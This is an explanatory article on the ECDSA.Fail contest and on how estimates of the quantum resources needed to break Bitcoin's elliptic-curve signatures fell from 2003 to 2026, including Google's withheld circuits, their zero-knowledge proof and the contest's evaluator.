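# The ECDSA.Fail challenge: how people and AI agents lowered the estimated cost of a quantum attack on Bitcoin signatures

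## Bitcoin signatures and the cost of a quantum attack

The company Eigen Labs opened ECDSA.Fail on 30 May 2026 as a public contest to design a quantum circuit that performs point addition with fewer resources. Point addition uses most of the resources in a quantum attack on Bitcoin and Ethereum signatures. In *ECDSA.Fail*, a paper dated 9 September, Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) reported that by 26 July more than 100 people working with AI agents had cut the contest's measure of the resources required by 86%. Nobody broke a key, because the circuits are designs for a quantum computer that no one has built. Long and colleagues write that the work "does not constitute an executable attack".

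### Private keys, public keys and the curve

To spend bitcoin, the owner signs a transaction with a private key, and everyone else on the network checks the signature with the matching public key. Bitcoin and Ethereum both use a signature scheme called ECDSA, the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm. Its private key is a whole number k, which the owner's software picks at random from about 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. Its public key is a point P, meaning a pair of coordinates, on a curve that all users share. They also share a starting point G, and the owner's software computes

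P = [k]G,

which is shorthand for adding k copies of G together. Anyone who knows k can sign. A thief who could work out k from P would therefore be able to spend the coins, and the forged signatures would be as valid as the owner's.

The shared curve, secp256k1, consists of the points (x, y) that satisfy y² = x³ + 7, plus a "point at infinity" that acts as zero. The coordinates are whole numbers, and all arithmetic is modulo the prime p = 2²⁵⁶ − 2³² − 977, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing each result by p.

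Computing P from k is quick. The software doubles G repeatedly to get [2]G, [4]G, [8]G and so on, then adds up the ones that make k, which takes a few hundred additions at most. Computing k from P is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. The best publicly known methods for solving it on ordinary computers need about as many steps as the square root of the number of points on the curve. One of them, the baby-step giant-step method, shows where the square root comes from. The attacker picks a number m close to that square root, so that any k can be written as i × m + j, with i and j no larger than about m. The attacker lists [0]G, [1]G, [2]G and so on up to [m − 1]G, then subtracts [m]G from P repeatedly until the result is on the list. The matching entry is [j]G, and the number of subtractions is i.

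For secp256k1, which has roughly 2²⁵⁶ points, this comes to about 2¹²⁸ steps, or 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine performing a billion billion steps a second would need around ten trillion years.

The words "publicly known" have mattered more since December 2026. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a New York Times report that AI models found an undisclosed weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography that can be exploited without a quantum computer. *AI Elliptic Curve Weakness* (Stone, 2026) notes that no laboratory or government agency has said the reported weakness affects secp256k1. The quantum attack is separate, and its outline has been public for three decades.

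### What Shor's algorithm changes

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm that solves the discrete logarithm problem in a number of steps that grows only as a modest power of the key length. It runs on qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. A qubit can be in a superposition of 0 and 1, and a register of 256 qubits can be in a superposition of all 2²⁵⁶ numbers it can hold. A circuit applied to the register acts on all of those numbers at once, but a measurement returns only one of them, at random, so an attacker can't simply try every key and read off the right one. A quantum algorithm has to make the parts of the superposition interfere, so that wrong answers mostly cancel and useful ones reinforce each other.

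Shor's algorithm does this with a function of two numbers:

f(u, v) = [u]G + [v]P.

Since P = [k]G, the result is the same as [u + kv]G. Lowering u by k and raising v by 1 therefore leaves the result unchanged. If k were 5, for example, f(7, 2) and f(2, 3) would both equal [17]G. The function repeats regularly across the grid of all pairs (u, v), and the direction of the repetition encodes the private key.

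The quantum computer prepares a superposition of all the pairs, computes f for them, and applies a Fourier transform, which turns a hidden repetition into something measurable. In the idealised version, the measurement gives two numbers c and d, with d equal to k × c modulo the number of points on the curve, and one division yields k. On a real machine, the numbers satisfy that relation only approximately, so an ordinary computer extracts candidates for k from them and tests each by checking whether [k]G is P. One run is enough more than half the time (Schrottenloher, 2026, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*).

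Almost all the work goes into computing f, which consists entirely of point additions. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, a white paper from Google's quantum computing group, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) call point addition the algorithm's primary bottleneck.

### One point addition by hand

To add two points (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), one first finds the slope λ of the line through them, and from it the coordinates of the sum (x₃, y₃):

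λ = (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁)

x₃ = λ² − x₁ − x₂

y₃ = λ(x₁ − x₃) − y₁

The rule fails if the two x-coordinates are equal, because the first line would divide by zero. Doubling a point therefore needs a different slope formula. Designers of attack circuits mostly ignore this exception because it almost never comes up among 2²⁵⁶ points.

The same equation modulo 17 gives a toy curve with 18 points, counting the point at infinity. The point (1, 5) lies on it because 5² = 25 and 1³ + 7 = 8 both leave a remainder of 8 when divided by 17. The point (3, 0) lies on it because 0² = 0 and 3³ + 7 = 34 both leave a remainder of 0. The line through these points has slope (0 − 5) / (3 − 1), or −5 divided by 2.

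Fractions do not exist in this arithmetic. To divide by 2 is to multiply by whichever number gives 1 when multiplied by 2, and modulo 17 that number is 9, because 2 × 9 = 18 and 18 leaves 1. Meanwhile −5 is the same as 12. So λ = 12 × 9 = 108, which leaves 6. The rest is multiplication and subtraction:

x₃ = 6² − 1 − 3 = 32, which leaves 15

y₃ = 6 × (1 − 15) − 5 = −89, which leaves 13

So (1, 5) + (3, 0) = (15, 13). This point is also on the curve, because 13² and 15³ + 7 both leave a remainder of 16 when divided by 17.

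Finding the 9 is called modular inversion. With a modulus of 17, one can find it by trial and error. With a 256-bit prime, software uses a variant of Euclid's algorithm for greatest common divisors that repeatedly subtracts and halves a pair of numbers until they can shrink no further. This takes little computation on an ordinary computer, but it accounts for most of the computing resources a quantum attack needs.

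### Why division is costly on a quantum computer

Quantum arithmetic has to be reversible because every operation on qubits except measurement can be run backwards. No step can destroy information. Ordinary arithmetic often destroys information. For example, the sum 15 alone doesn't show whether the inputs were 7 and 8 or 5 and 10. A reversible circuit therefore has to keep enough of its input to undo each step.

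Such circuits rely mainly on the Toffoli gate, which acts on three qubits and flips the third if the first two are both 1. This lets it compute a logical AND while preserving the inputs, and addition uses AND to compute carries. Adding two 256-bit numbers takes roughly 256 Toffoli gates by the usual count.

Ordinary software running Euclid's method checks the current pair of numbers, swaps or subtracts accordingly, and stops when it has finished. A quantum circuit running the method on a superposition holds many different numbers at once, which need different actions and finish at different times. Its designer must lay out a fixed sequence of rounds long enough for practically every input and include every possible action in each round, with control qubits that switch each action on or off.

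The inversion circuit in Litinski's *How to compute a 256-bit elliptic curve private key* (2023) has 512 rounds for a 256-bit number. Each round uses about 3,300 Toffoli gates and adds one qubit to the record needed to run the round in reverse later. Inversion takes about 1.7 million Toffoli gates, compared with about 150,000 for a multiplication. It also needs the most memory. *Quantum resource estimates for computing elliptic curve discrete logarithms* (2017) reports detailed simulations of point addition in which the number of qubits in use peaks during inversion, and multiplication can reuse the space that inversion requires.

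The circuit holds these leftover records, its intermediate values, in scratch qubits, and it cannot simply discard them. While a scratch qubit still carries information about the data, it is entangled with the result, and the branches of the superposition do not interfere as Shor's algorithm requires. The circuit must therefore return every scratch qubit to 0, which is called uncomputation. The standard method, from the physicist Charles Bennett, is to copy out the answer and then run the whole calculation backwards, which roughly doubles the number of gates. A newer method measures some of the scratch qubits and corrects for the disturbance this causes. It saves Toffoli gates, but a missed correction leaves an unwanted phase, such as a flipped sign, on some branches, which can ruin the interference even when every output number is right.

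The toy sum shows how this works for point addition. Suppose the circuit keeps a running total, at present (3, 0), and adds the fixed point (1, 5) to it. The total becomes (15, 13), and the slope 6 is still sitting in scratch memory. The old total is gone, so the circuit cannot recompute the slope the way it first did. But the slope also follows from the new total, by rearranging the formula for y₃:

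λ = (y₃ + y₁) / (x₁ − x₃) = (13 + 5) / (1 − 15)

Modulo 17, the top leaves 1 and the bottom leaves 3, and 1 divided by 3 is 6, because 3 × 6 = 18, which also leaves 1. The circuit can therefore recompute the 6 from the new total and use it to cancel the stored copy. Long and colleagues credit this observation to Proos and Zalka, who worked out the first detailed circuits for the attack. Recomputing the 6 lets the circuit overwrite the old total with the sum, but it requires a second division. In Schrottenloher's circuit, too, the two division-like steps use the most resources.

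### From one addition to a full attack

A full attack must compute [u]G + [v]P, where u and v have 256 bits each. The direct method processes one bit at a time. Each bit of u has a fixed point ([1]G, [2]G, [4]G, [8]G and so on), which the circuit adds to a running total if the bit is 1. The circuit does the same for v with multiples of P, so it needs 512 conditional additions in total.

Windowed addition processes the bits in groups. For example, 13 is 1101 in binary, so the one-bit method computes [13]G with four additions, one of which adds nothing. Splitting 1101 into 11 and 01 reduces this to two additions, of [12]G and [1]G, provided the circuit can select each from a table of four precomputed points. With windows of 16 bits, the 512 bits form 32 groups, and each group selects one point from a table of 2¹⁶, or 65,536. An ordinary computer prepares the tables in advance. Because the bits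 in each group are in superposition, the point they select is too. Its coordinates are therefore quantum data, unlike in the one-bit method, where the added point is a constant that the designer can build into the circuit.

Lookups also use gates, about one Toffoli gate per table entry. Schrottenloher counts three lookups for each addition, or 196,608 gates, and assumes that clearing the looked-up values takes almost no gates. *Space-Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Resource Estimation* (2026) more cautiously allows for six lookups. Either way, the lookups use far fewer gates than the addition, which takes millions. Wider windows would soon change that, because every extra bit doubles the table. At 20 bits, three lookups would take over 3 million gates, more than the addition itself in the best designs of 2026, and the wider windows would only reduce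 the number of additions from 32 to 26.

Two published shortcuts reduce the 32 additions to 28. The running total starts at zero, so the circuit can write the first looked-up point straight into memory instead of adding it. The last three additions are unnecessary because an ordinary computer can find the 48 bits they would have supplied. Litinski proposed finding those bits by brute force, which would take about a million hours of processor time at a few cents an hour. A more efficient search makes that cost trivial. In *Quantum resource estimates for computing binary elliptic curve discrete logarithms* (2025), which deals with a different family of curves, finding 48 bits takes at most 2²⁵ point additions. That would take about 14 minutes at the paper's rate of 40,000 additions a second for a very slow processor.

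The Toffoli count of a complete attack is then roughly

28 × (cost of one addition + 3 × 2¹⁶).

If one addition took 2 million Toffoli gates, the attack would take about 62 million. Processing one bit at a time, with equivalent shortcuts, would take about 450 additions, or 900 million gates.

The qubit count does not multiply in this way, because all the additions reuse the same qubits. A standard variant of the Fourier transform also lets the computer process u and v piece by piece with recycled qubits, so it does not have to store them in full. A full attack therefore needs about as many qubits as one windowed addition. This is why results from a contest about a single addition can help estimate the cost of the whole attack, even though no contestant assembled the full circuit.

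### Measuring the cost: qubits times Toffoli gates

The qubits discussed so far are logical qubits, which are reliable enough for millions of operations in a row. Babbush and colleagues assume that physical qubits, the actual devices, have an error about once in a thousand operations, in line with demonstrated hardware. Error correction builds each logical qubit from many physical ones and repeatedly checks them for errors. In the surface code, the best-understood scheme, one logical qubit takes hundreds or thousands of physical qubits.

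Under the surface code, error correction also makes Toffoli gates require far more resources than many other operations, such as flipping one qubit depending on the state of another. Toffoli gates consume specially prepared quantum states, which the machine has to make and purify as it runs. Designers therefore count Toffoli gates and largely ignore other gates.

The contest's score combines the two quantities:

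score = Q × T

Q is the largest number of logical qubits in use at once. T is the number of Toffoli gates the circuit executes, averaged over test inputs because some gates run only for certain inputs. The score is Q times T, and lower is better. A circuit with 1,000 qubits and 2 million gates scores 2 billion, and so does one with 2,000 qubits and 1 million gates.

The product is a rough measure of space multiplied by time. If a machine executes its Toffoli gates one after another, T determines the running time, and the machine has to protect its qubits from errors throughout. Errors have more chances to occur in a longer computation, so each logical qubit needs stronger protection, which requires more physical qubits. Litinski describes the product of qubits and Toffoli gates as the usual cost function for machines in which only neighbouring qubits interact.

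Long and colleagues say explicitly that the score does not estimate physical resources. It omits depth, the length of the longest chain of gates that must run one after another, so two circuits with equal Q and T get equal scores even if only one of them can run many gates in parallel. The score also omits data movement, memory access and the overhead of error correction.

These omissions can have a large effect. Litinski compares two hypothetical trapped-ion machines that run the same algorithm with the same 109 million Toffoli gates. The first has links only between neighbours, performs one Toffoli gate every four cycles, and takes 160 days per key. The second has long-distance links, performs around 50 Toffoli gates per cycle, and takes 16 hours with slightly less hardware. Q × T doesn't account for this difference, so it predicts the duration of an attack poorly, although it is a fair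 way to rank similar circuits.

A circuit designer can use more qubits to save gates, or more gates to save qubits. For example, keeping an intermediate result in memory until the circuit needs it again uses more qubits, while clearing it and computing it a second time uses more gates. Some adders need fewer Toffoli gates if they have spare scratch qubits, and Schrottenloher chooses among several adders according to how many qubits are free at each point in the circuit.

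Full-attack figures from Babbush and colleagues show how many extra gates it can take to save a few qubits. One of their two Google circuits needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 and 70 million. They estimate that either would need fewer than half a million physical qubits. Multiplying logical qubits by gates gives nearly the same product for both, 108 billion and about 102 billion. A design by Chevignard and colleagues uses 1,100 logical qubits, only 100 fewer than the first Google circuit. But it needs more than 100 billion gates, which makes its product about a thousand times as high.

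## Cost estimates from 2003 to Google's withheld circuit of March 2026

### From a paper design to a tested circuit

Proos and Zalka published the first detailed estimate of the resources needed for the attack in 2003. In *Shor's discrete logarithm quantum algorithm for elliptic curves*, they estimated that breaking a 256-bit key would take about 1,500 logical qubits. They compared this with RSA, an older public-key system that an attacker can break by factoring a large number. A 3,072-bit RSA key is about as hard for ordinary computers to break as a 256-bit elliptic-curve key, but they estimated that a quantum computer would need about 6,144 qubits to factor it. They concluded that elliptic curves were the easier target for a quantum computer.

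Their main difficulty was that Euclid's algorithm takes more steps for some inputs than for others. They designed a circuit that cycles through five small operations. Each branch of the superposition carries a few control qubits that record which operation it needs next, and the other operations leave it unchanged. Every branch can then move through the algorithm at its own pace. A branch that has finished counts the remaining cycles so that the circuit can start undoing the work at the right point.

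Proos and Zalka also introduced a memory-saving technique they called register sharing. Euclid's algorithm works on two pairs of numbers. Within each pair, one number grows as the other shrinks, and their product never exceeds the prime p, so the two fit into roughly the space of one 256-bit number. However, the boundary between them lies in a different place in each branch. Proos and Zalka ran the algorithm six million times on an ordinary computer, for keys of various lengths n, and never saw a number exceed its expected length by more than 2√n bits, which is 32 bits for a 256-bit key. They gave each number that much spare room and accepted that a few branches might still overflow. Without register sharing, the attack would have needed about 1,800 qubits.

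They measured running time in one-bit additions, each using about three Toffoli gates. Their formula gives roughly 12 billion Toffoli gates for the 1,500-qubit version.

Nobody had yet built these circuits in software, so it was unclear whether they would work as described. In *Quantum resource estimates for computing elliptic curve discrete logarithms*, Martin Roetteler and three colleagues at Microsoft Research programmed point addition down to the individual gate and ran it on a conventional server. An ordinary computer can't simulate thousands of qubits in general, but it can easily simulate a circuit made of Toffoli gates, which turns one definite input into one definite output, as ordinary logic does. Simulating point addition on a standard 256-bit curve took a little over an hour.

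The tested circuit needed 2,330 qubits, and the full attack about 126 billion Toffoli gates, both well above the 2003 figures. Roetteler and colleagues had chosen a binary version of Euclid's algorithm, which uses only additions, subtractions and halvings. It is simpler to program than long division, but the circuit has to keep a record of every round. They also put saving qubits ahead of saving gates, so their adders used many gates. The estimates rose partly because the 2003 figures described what a good circuit might achieve, while the 2017 figures came from a circuit that people had run.

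### Cheaper arithmetic

In *Improved quantum circuits for elliptic curve discrete logarithms* (2020), Häner, Jaques and colleagues removed much of the repeated work in the 2017 circuit. They replaced one-bit-at-a-time addition with windowed addition, which they adapted from earlier work on RSA. They also rewrote the inversion, which uses a binary algorithm with four possible cases in each round. The 2017 circuit had separate additions, doublings and halvings for these cases. The new circuit first swaps the numbers into position so that one set of operations handles all four.

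Reordering the steps of a division also halved the number of passes through the inversion circuit. The 2017 circuit computed an inverse, copied it out, and ran the inversion backwards to clear its scratch qubits. After multiplying by the inverse, it ran the whole inversion forwards and backwards again to erase the copy. Häner and colleagues instead multiply while the scratch values are still in memory and clear everything afterwards.

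Their smallest design has 2,124 qubits and, by their count, about 7 billion T gates, 119 times fewer than the 2017 circuit. A T gate is a more basic operation than a Toffoli gate, but it also takes a lot of resources on an error-corrected machine. Since a Toffoli gate takes between four and seven T gates, depending on how it is built, the design would need between 1 and 2 billion Toffoli gates. They also published a version with 2,619 qubits that minimises T gates and one with 2,871 that minimises depth, because the smallest number of logical qubits does not always give the smallest or fastest machine.

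Other researchers tried to lower the estimate by changing the hardware. *Performance Analysis of a Repetition Cat Code Architecture* (2023) estimates that 126,133 "cat qubits" could find a 256-bit key in nine hours. Cat qubits are superconducting devices designed to make one of the two main kinds of error very rare. The paper's logical circuit uses a little over 2,300 qubits, about the same as in 2017.

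### Why Litinski's title says 50 million

Litinski, who works at the quantum computing company PsiQuantum, made the next large cut in the gate count in 2023. His design needs about 200 million Toffoli gates to find a single private key, and this is the figure that both Babbush and colleagues and Schrottenloher give. An attacker who targets many keys can bring the average down to about 50 million gates per key, which is the basis for the phrase "only 50 million Toffoli gates" in Litinski's title.

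One windowed addition in Litinski's design, including the table lookup, takes about 8.4 million Toffoli gates. He counts 13 such additions per key, or 109 million gates. This covers only the half of Shor's algorithm that uses the public key. The other half uses multiples of the shared starting point G and leaves the computer in a quantum state that works equally well for every key on the curve. Litinski proposed preparing that state once and reusing it for successive keys until an error spoils it. He designed the error correction so that the state would last for about nine keys on average. An attack on a single key needs the full preparation, so the two halves together take a little over 200 million gates.

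To get from 109 million down to 50 million, the attacker also has to work on several keys at once and share the inversions among them. In the toy arithmetic modulo 17, for example, the product of 2 and 3 is 6, and the inverse of 6 is 3, because 6 × 3 = 18, which leaves a remainder of 1. Multiplying that inverse by 3 gives 9, the inverse of 2, and multiplying it by 2 gives 6, the inverse of 3. One inversion and three multiplications thus replace two inversions, which saves gates because an inversion takes many more gates than a multiplication.

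With k keys in progress at once, his count per key is

(44 + 65/k) million Toffoli gates.

Computing one key at a time takes 109 million gates. Computing nine at a time with shared inversions lowers this to about 51 million per key, close to the figure in the title, but needs around 27,000 logical qubits, because each key takes 3,000. The number of qubits grows ninefold while the gates per key only halve, so the product of qubits and gates gets worse on a machine that links only neighbouring qubits. Litinski therefore recommends sharing inversions only on machines with long-distance links between qubits.

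### Google's two circuits

Babbush and colleagues published their white paper in March 2026, with co-authors from Stanford, Berkeley and the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports Ethereum's development. The journal *PRX Quantum* has since published it, according to the reference list of *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026).

The white paper's two full attacks use two circuits for point addition. The low-qubit circuit uses at most 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates. The low-gate circuit uses at most 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million Toffoli gates. These bounds would give contest scores of about 3.17 billion and 2.99 billion.

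The formula for a complete attack, with its 28 windowed additions, connects these figures to the totals. For the low-gate circuit it gives

(2,100,000 + 196,608) × 28 = 64,305,024,

which is inside the white paper's bound of 70 million. The low-qubit circuit comes to about 81 million, inside the bound of 90 million. Both results leave room for smaller costs that the formula omits, such as clearing the looked-up values. The qubits agree as well. A windowed addition needs 16 more to hold the bits that select a table entry, which makes 1,191 and 1,441, inside the bounds of 1,200 and 1,450.

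The table compares these figures with the earlier ones. All are for finding a single 256-bit key. The Toffoli counts for 2003 and 2020 are rough because they were converted from other units.

| Estimate | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Qubits × gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proos and Zalka, 2003 | 1,500 | 12 billion | 18 trillion |
| Roetteler and colleagues, 2017 | 2,330 | 126 billion | 294 trillion |
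| Häner and colleagues, 2020 | 2,124 | 1–2 billion | 2–4 trillion |
| Litinski, 2023 | 3,000 | 218 million | 654 billion |
| Babbush and colleagues, 2026, low-qubit | 1,200 | 90 million | 108 billion |
| Babbush and colleagues, 2026, low-gate | 1,450 | 70 million | 102 billion |

Babbush and colleagues say their circuits reduce the product of qubits and gates by roughly an order of magnitude compared with earlier work. The reduction is closer to a factor of six compared with Litinski's figures, and even that may overstate the gain because he deliberately rounded his qubit count up. Both designs use 16-bit windows, so most of the gain in gates comes from the point addition itself. Each windowed addition takes 8.4 million gates in Litinski's design and 2.3 million, including lookups, in Google's low-gate circuit.

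### Why Google withheld the circuits

Researchers who estimate the resources needed for quantum attacks have usually published their circuits in full so that others can check them. Google's group did the same with its work on RSA. In March 2026, however, Babbush and colleagues published the resource counts but kept the circuits secret. They argue that quantum computing has advanced far enough for a detailed attack design to be useful to a criminal or a hostile state.

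Babbush and colleagues model their approach on computer security. Someone who finds a flaw in a program normally tells its makers first and publishes the details after they have had time to fix it. The delay usually lasts a few months but can be longer if the flaw is hard to repair. Babbush and colleagues count elliptic-curve signatures among the hard cases, because replacing the signatures on a blockchain takes years of preparation and the agreement of a large community with no central authority.

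Staying silent was also risky, because people who overestimate the resources an attack needs may put off replacing the signatures until it is too late. But announcing an estimate without evidence could also do harm, since a cryptocurrency's value depends partly on public confidence and anyone could frighten its holders with an invented figure. Babbush and colleagues therefore wanted outsiders to be able to verify their estimates without seeing the circuits.

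In April 2026 Han Luo and colleagues published *Space-Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Resource Estimation*, which turned the register sharing of 2003 into an explicit circuit that is correct for every input. Their attack needs 1,333 logical qubits. They wrote that they could not explicitly compare their work with Google's because Google had not disclosed the technical details.

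### A proof without the circuit

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, the security firm Trail of Bits explains the idea with a program that adds two private numbers and publishes the total. If the total is 5, the proof shows that somebody ran the program on two numbers and got 5, but a reader can't tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

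In Google's case, the private input was a circuit, and the program was a tester that checked the circuit and counted its resources. Google ran the tester inside software called SP1, which simulates a simple processor and records its state after every instruction. Each state follows from the previous one by fixed rules, so a correct run satisfies a very large set of equations. SP1 condenses the evidence that the run satisfies them into a short proof that anyone can check.

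The tester first computes a fingerprint of the circuit, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the design. Google published the fingerprint, which ties the proof to one circuit. The tester then generates 9,024 pseudo-random inputs for point addition, using the circuit's own data as the starting value, so Google could not simply pick inputs that its circuit handled well. Next it simulates the circuit on all of them and compares the results with the correct sums. Finally it checks the qubit count, the total operation count and the average Toffoli gate count against the stated limits.

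The simulation is feasible for much the same reason as in 2017. Unlike plain Toffoli circuits, Google's circuits also clear scratch qubits by measuring them. Babbush and colleagues call these "kickmix" circuits. An ordinary computer can still simulate such a circuit efficiently if the circuit starts from a definite input.

No one could test every possible input, but Shor's algorithm does not require a perfect circuit. If 1% of the points in the superposition are wrong, the algorithm fails at most 1% of the time. A circuit that gave wrong answers on more than 1% of inputs would pass all 9,024 tests with a probability of at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 1 in 2¹³⁰. Google could have tried many slightly different circuits in the hope that a faulty one would pass by luck, but the odds were too low for this to work.

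The proof therefore gives strong evidence that Google had point-addition circuits within the stated limits, provided the tester is sound. It does not cover the rest of the attack. Readers still have to rely on the formula for combining the additions, whose parts were already public, and on Google's hardware assumptions, which determine the number of physical qubits and the running time. Babbush and colleagues also note that the proof system itself relies on elliptic curves, so a large enough quantum computer could forge the proof.

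Google released the tester, with its simulator and instructions for generating proofs. Anyone with a design for point addition could now test it on the same number of inputs and count its qubits and gates by the same rules. Outsiders could also inspect the tester for mistakes.

### The forged proof

In April 2026, about two weeks after Google's announcement, Trail of Bits published a proof that appeared to beat both of Google's circuits. The claimed circuit used 1,164 qubits, no Toffoli gates and 8.3 million total operations, compared with Google's limit of 17 million. Google's original verification code accepted the proof.

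The firm had exploited several programming errors in the tester to make it approve a design that no quantum computer could run and undercount the resources the design needed. It had made no advance in quantum computing. The cryptography worked as intended, and the proof correctly showed that the tester had run and approved a circuit, but approval no longer meant that the circuit was valid. Until Google corrected the errors, nobody could tell whether a proof, including those Google had published, was forged or based on a real improvement.

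According to Trail of Bits, Google responded quickly and patched its proof, and the errors did not affect Google's scientific claims. The 17 April version of the white paper gives new fingerprints for the two circuits. Babbush and colleagues say that the fingerprints changed because they were computed differently, and that the circuits are identical.

Trail of Bits notes that readers of a zero-knowledge proof rely on the programming language, the compiler, the proof system and the people who wrote the tester, whereas readers of an ordinary paper rely on experts who have examined the design. The firm also credits Google for releasing the code, without which it would not have found the errors. The corrected tester is harder to exploit, so Google's figures are better supported than before.

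It could not reveal how Google had reached them. Trail of Bits noted that any such design would have to overcome the difficulty of fitting the 512-qubit record that earlier binary inversion circuits keep into a total of 1,175 qubits. Schrottenloher published an open design with similar resource counts in June.

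## The challenge opens in May 2026: its task, rules and checks

Eigen Labs opened ECDSA.Fail on 30 May 2026. The contest adopted the restricted circuit language of Google's tester, its way of counting Toffoli gates, and its test of each circuit on 9,024 inputs. It did not need a zero-knowledge proof, because contestants submitted their circuits openly.

In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, a blog post of 1 June, Gidney (2026) calls the contest "a direct consequence of our paper". Gidney, one of the Google authors, had found the more efficient point addition a year earlier. He argues that announcing a result while withholding the method attracts attention. He thinks this could easily multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred in a field as small as quantum computing.

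Eigen Labs had already begun work on the problem. According to the news site Coinlive, EigenCloud founder Sreeram Kannan announced that two members of his team had used AI agents over a weekend to reach about 80% of Google's result. Coinlive does not explain what the percentage measures. It reports that the undergraduate Gautham Anant had improved existing circuits about twofold, and that the 18-year-old Gajesh Naik had improved them further with a custom cluster of agents.

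Anant and Naik organised the contest with Soubhik Deb, also of Eigen Labs, and Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation. Drake had co-written the white paper by Babbush and colleagues, who kept their circuits secret. Long and colleagues defend the contest's openness, arguing that it lets others reproduce the work and helps people judge how soon they need to replace their signatures.

Anyone with access to the code repository could enter. Long and colleagues name 29 contributors and list the others by their GitHub usernames. Many of the paper's authors work for blockchain companies such as StarkWare and Brevis, and they include a researcher from Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań. Joe Doyle of Trail of Bits, the firm that had forged a proof with Google's original tester, also took part. Naik both organised the challenge and competed in it.

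### Adding a point in place

A contest circuit receives a point R in two 256-qubit registers, one for each coordinate, and a point A as ordinary numbers. It must replace R with R + A in the same registers, which designers call an in-place operation.

The earlier toy sum modulo 17, with R = (3, 0) and A = (1, 5), shows why the coordinates need only two registers. Subtracting A's coordinates from R's leaves 2 in the first register and 12 in the second. Dividing the second by the first replaces the 12 with the slope, 6. The circuit then adds three times A's x-coordinate to the first register, making 5, and subtracts 6², leaving 3. This is A's x-coordinate minus the sum's, or 1 − 15 modulo 17.

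Multiplying the slope in the second register by 3 gives 18, which is 1 modulo 17. Subtracting A's y-coordinate then gives 13, and subtracting the first register from A's x-coordinate gives 15. The registers now hold the sum, (15, 13). The multiplication by 3 is the second of the two division-like steps, because a circuit that divides by 3 in place can be run backwards to multiply by 3. Both steps need many scratch qubits while they run.

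For a given A, the sequence fails for four values of R:

- The point at infinity has no coordinates to put in the registers. For the same reason, A cannot be the point at infinity either.
- If R = A, or if R = −A, which has the same x-coordinate as A and the opposite y-coordinate, the first division is by zero.
- If R = −2A, the sum is −A, and the later multiplication is by zero.

For the last case on the toy curve, if A = (1, 5), then −2A = (2, 7). The ordinary formula works, giving a slope of 2 and a sum of (1, 12). But the in-place sequence multiplies the slope by 1 − 1 = 0. Every slope would give the same result, so the circuit would lose information it needs to run backwards.

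The evaluator, the contest's testing program, skips points at infinity and pairs with equal x-coordinates. It does not check for R = −2A, because a random test has about a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of hitting that case.

The task closely matches the additions in the one-bit version of Shor's algorithm, except that it leaves out the control that turns each addition on or off. It differs more from windowed addition, in which the added point is quantum data. A contest circuit needs changes before it can be used in either attack.

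### Why an ordinary computer can test the circuits

Describing a general state of n qubits can take 2ⁿ numbers, one for each combination of 0s and 1s. The contest's starting circuit has 2,715 qubits, so no ordinary computer could store a general state of them. The evaluator avoids this problem by accepting only circuits written in the restricted "kickmix" language.

Trail of Bits gives the example of a circuit that adds 1 to a three-bit number. Its first gate, a Toffoli, flips the left bit if the other two are both 1. The second flips the middle bit if the right bit is 1, and the third flips the right bit. If the number is 101 (5), the first gate does nothing, the second gives 111 and the third gives 110 (6). A simulator has to track only three bits, and point addition works the same way with more bits and millions of gates.

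The language also has gates that flip the sign of a branch without changing its bits, for instance when two particular qubits are both 1. These signs affect interference, so the simulator records them along with the bits.

The challenge doesn't allow a standalone Hadamard gate, which turns a definite 0 or 1 into an equal superposition of both. Hadamard gates applied to 100 qubits would create 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, and Toffoli gates could then entangle the qubits in complicated ways. Together, the two kinds of gate can express any quantum computation, so no efficient simulator is known for circuits that use both freely. Long and colleagues note that even letting contestants prepare reusable qubits in an equal superposition would be too permissive, because contestants could use those qubits to build a Hadamard gate.

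The one exception is a Hadamard followed immediately by a measurement that uses up the qubit. Circuits need this operation to clear scratch memory efficiently. If a scratch qubit holds the AND of two other qubits, the measurement gives 0 or 1 at random. After a 0, nothing else has changed. After a 1, the sign has flipped in every branch where the AND was 1. The circuit can repair this with a gate that flips the sign if the two original qubits are both 1. That gate takes far fewer resources than the second Toffoli that would otherwise clear the scratch qubit.

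With these restrictions, a circuit that starts from a definite input never spreads over more than a few combinations. Testing definite inputs also shows how the circuit behaves in a superposition, because quantum operations are linear. This means a circuit acts on each branch of a superposition as if it were the only one. If the circuit gives the right output with the right sign for two inputs, it also handles any superposition of them correctly.

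The evaluator counts each Toffoli gate that runs, including the variant that flips a sign instead of a bit. It doesn't count a gate when ordinary bits, such as A's coordinates or an earlier measurement result, turn that gate off.

### Output, scratch memory and phase

The evaluator checks every test in three ways, and a circuit must have no failures in any of them.

The first check compares the output with the correct value of R + A. In a full attack, a wrong sum would put a branch at the wrong point on the curve, and the error would carry through the remaining additions. That branch would no longer interfere correctly with the others, so it would add noise to the measurement that should reveal the private key.

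The second check is that every scratch qubit has returned to 0, and the third is that no branch has a leftover phase, such as a flipped sign. A circuit can fail either check even when all its outputs are correct.

A single qubit shows the damage these faults can do. Suppose it is in an equal superposition of 0 and 1, and a Hadamard gate then acts on it. Each branch contributes to both possible measurement results. The contributions to 0 are ½ and ½, which add to 1, while the contributions to 1 are ½ and −½, which cancel. The measurement therefore always gives 0.

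If an earlier fault flipped the sign of the second branch, the contributions to 0 cancel instead, and the measurement always gives 1. If the fault left a copy of the qubit in scratch memory, the branches differ in that memory, so their contributions can no longer add or cancel and the result is 0 or 1 at random.

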